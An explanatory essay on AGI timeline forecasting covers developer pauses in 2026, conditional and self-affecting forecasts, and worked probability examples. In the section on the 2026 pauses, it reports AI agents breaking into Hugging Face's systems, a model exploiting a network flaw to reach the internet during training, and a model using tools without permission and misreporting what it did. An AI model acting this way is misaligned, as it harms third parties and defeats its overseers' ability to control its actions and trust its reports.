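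If the training scheme cost £10 million, it would be worth funding at any probability from 20% to 60%, so the advisers would not need to settle their disagreement. At £70 million, it would not be worth funding at any probability in that range. At £30 million, the city has to judge whether the correct probability is more likely to be near the bottom or the top of the range, or look for a smaller scheme that it can expand later.

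## Forecasts that depend on whether developers hold back

The companies that train the most advanced models can influence when AGI arrives, unlike a city, which can prepare for it but has almost no influence over the timing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately slowed down, which makes it harder to assume that developers will build a system as soon as they can.

### The pauses of 2026

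In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on its Astra models were still on hold in mid-August.

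On 20 September, another OpenAI model used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet during training. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese news site IT之家.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release the GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the company had designed it to work more independently and not give up easily. In tests, the model sometimes tried to use tools without permission, and it was more likely to give a misleading account of what it had done.

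Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident.

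Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a document where false statements carry legal risk. The delay was probably real, though outsiders can't check its length.

All of these pauses lasted days or weeks, and neither company wants to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws to limit how fast companies can advance. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies had comparable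 standards. Confidence in a longer slowdown should therefore depend largely on whether competitors or governments join in.

### Able to train, trained, released

A forecast that "AGI arrives by 2030" could mean that a developer is able to train it by then, has trained it, or has released it. The events of 2026 separated the three:

| System, at the end of November 2026 | A developer could train it | A developer has trained it | The public can use it |
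|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next model | Probably | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Astra 6.2, a later OpenAI model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zvi Mowshowitz's late-November newsletter, *AI #196*, mentions the release of Astra 6.2, so OpenAI released a newer model within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Origo adds that OpenAI can still use the shelved model as a basis for further training.

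OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another stage between training and release, in which employees use a model for practical work. A company could therefore benefit from an AGI for months before anyone outside knew it existed.

When developers hold back, the absence of a new system is also weaker evidence that they can't build it. Suppose you give a 50% probability to a company being able to train a certain system this year. If it would release such a system by December with 90% probability, and December passes without a release, your credence that it was able to train one should fall to

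(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

If the company is cautious and would release it with only 40% probability, your credence should fall only to 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its software engineers. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, were only slightly earlier.

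A much bigger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50% probability before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

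The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They reran their model, keeping only the simulations with a speed-up of that size, and got a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% probability to a speed-up this large by November. The February 2027 date therefore depends on a small and unusual set of simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

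There are also reasons to doubt the METR report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it was commercially sensitive. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse at real research than such forecasts imply. Mowshowitz expects faster progress than Naam, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

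### Turning such a number into an occurrence forecast

A forecast that assumes no slowdown is a conditional forecast. It is close to a feasibility forecast because it describes what developers would achieve if they didn't hold back. To find the probability that somebody will actually build the system, you also need to know how likely developers are to hold back and what would happen if they did:

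P(built by T) = P(no restraint) × P(built by T, given no restraint) + P(restraint) × P(built by T, given restraint).

Suppose the probability is 60% without restraint and 20% with it, and you think restraint is as likely as not. Then

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The same method works for the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, if we assume that this range also depends on no substantial slowdown. Someone who gives such a slowdown a 30% probability, and thinks that in that case AI would have a 10% probability of automating all white-collar work before 2028, would lower the range to about 28–49%.

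These forecasts also depend on what counts as restraint. Amodei calls six weeks of restraint "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's cooperation.

A six-week delay across the whole industry would change most forecasts little. If a 50% probability is spread evenly over the next 60 weeks, losing six of them lowers it by five percentage points. If only one company waits and a competitor is just as close, the date may not change at all. Anyone who counts a six-week delay as restraint should therefore use a probability close to 60% for that case, not 20%.

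### Forecasting your own decision

An outsider can reasonably be 50% confident that a company will pause, but it is less clear whether the chief executive who has to make that decision can reasonably have the same confidence.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people can't have probabilities for options they are still choosing between. One of the arguments uses betting prices. If an AI company's chief executive is 50% confident of ordering a pause, 50p should be a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the company pauses. But the chief executive controls the outcome, and can buy the ticket, order the pause and collect the pound. The price they would pay therefore doesn't measure how confident they were of ordering a pause.

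The philosopher Alan Hájek disagrees with Spohn and Levi. His side argues that the ticket shows only that bets are a poor way to measure this kind of confidence. People often say they'll probably go to a party while they are still free to stay at home. This reply seems right, but a chief executive doesn't need a probability of pausing to decide whether to pause. The decision depends on how the future would differ between pausing and not pausing, and the 40% in the example above hides that difference by averaging the two.

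Amodei similarly thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

The chief executive does need probabilities for what other people will do. Suppose there are two leading companies, and the probability of AGI by some date is 20% if both pause, 50% if only one does, and 60% if neither does. The chief executive thinks the other company is 60% likely to pause if this one does, and 20% likely otherwise. The probability of AGI by that date is then

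0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 32% with a pause, and

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58% without one.

If the competitor had a 20% chance of pausing whatever the developer decided, the developer's pause would lower the probability only to 44%. Nearly half of the effect in the first case comes from influencing the competitor.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect their readers' decisions. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and list it among the limitations of current forecasting methods. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around that pace, which helped make the prediction come true. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could have the same effect by attracting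 investment.

Forecasts could also lead developers to hold back. Lifland and colleagues followed their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agree to one, nobody will be able to score the forecast, because its condition will not have been met. Critics may still say it was wrong if there is no Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for the effect. Suppose the probability of AGI by some date is 60% without a pause and 20% with one, and the probability of a pause always equals the published forecast, f. A forecast that is still right after people have read it must satisfy

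f = (1 − f) × 0.6 + f × 0.2, so f = 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%.

Suppose the government will order a pause if the published forecast is at least 50%, and won't otherwise. If forecasters publish 60%, the government orders the pause and the probability drops to 20%. If they publish 20%, there is no pause and the probability is 60%. Any single number they publish will be wrong. They can still publish two conditional forecasts, 60% without a pause and 20% with one, which remain correct whatever the government does.

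### Which number suits which decision

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because decision-makers who are given a 20% probability of some event learn little about whether a particular action would change it. A regulator considering a pause therefore needs one forecast with the pause and one without it.

However, the regulator can't get these two numbers just by comparing futures in which developers slow down with futures in which they don't. Developers are more likely to slow down when progress is alarmingly fast. In this invented example, fast and slow progress are equally likely:

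| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that developers slow down by themselves | 80% | 20% |
| AGI by the deadline, without a slowdown | 90% | 20% |
| AGI by the deadline, with a slowdown | 50% | 5% |

Slowing down lowers the probability of AGI whether progress is fast or slow. But AGI is more likely in the futures where developers choose to slow down, because 80% of those futures have fast progress, compared with 20% of the others. The probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41% if developers choose to slow down and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% if they don't. To judge a rule, the regulator should instead ask what would happen if everyone had to slow down, however fast progress was. The probability would then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%, compared with 55% if nobody slowed down. The rule would have a smaller effect if some developers would slow down anyway. Allowing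 for that, the overall probability without the rule is 37.5%, so the rule would lower it by ten percentage points.

Someone deciding whether to train as an accountant can't order a pause in AI development, so they need the occurrence forecast. It should cover systems that employers can buy, because a model that its developer has shelved won't replace accountants. If AGI is 40% likely to exist by some date and, in that case, 80% likely to be on sale by then, the relevant figure is 32%. Employers may then take years to adopt it. People who work at AI companies are an exception, since their employer could use a new model long before releasing it.

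A safety researcher may care most about the earliest dates in the feasibility forecast. Suppose a method for controlling advanced AI takes two years to develop, and there is a 15% probability that some company will be able to train a dangerous system sooner than that. The researcher can't rely on a voluntary pause for more time, because the company can end it whenever it likes. Waiting for a release date would also be a mistake, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. But there is an 85% probability that no company will be able to train such a system within two years, so a better method that takes five years may also be worth starting now. Mowshowitz similarly advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.
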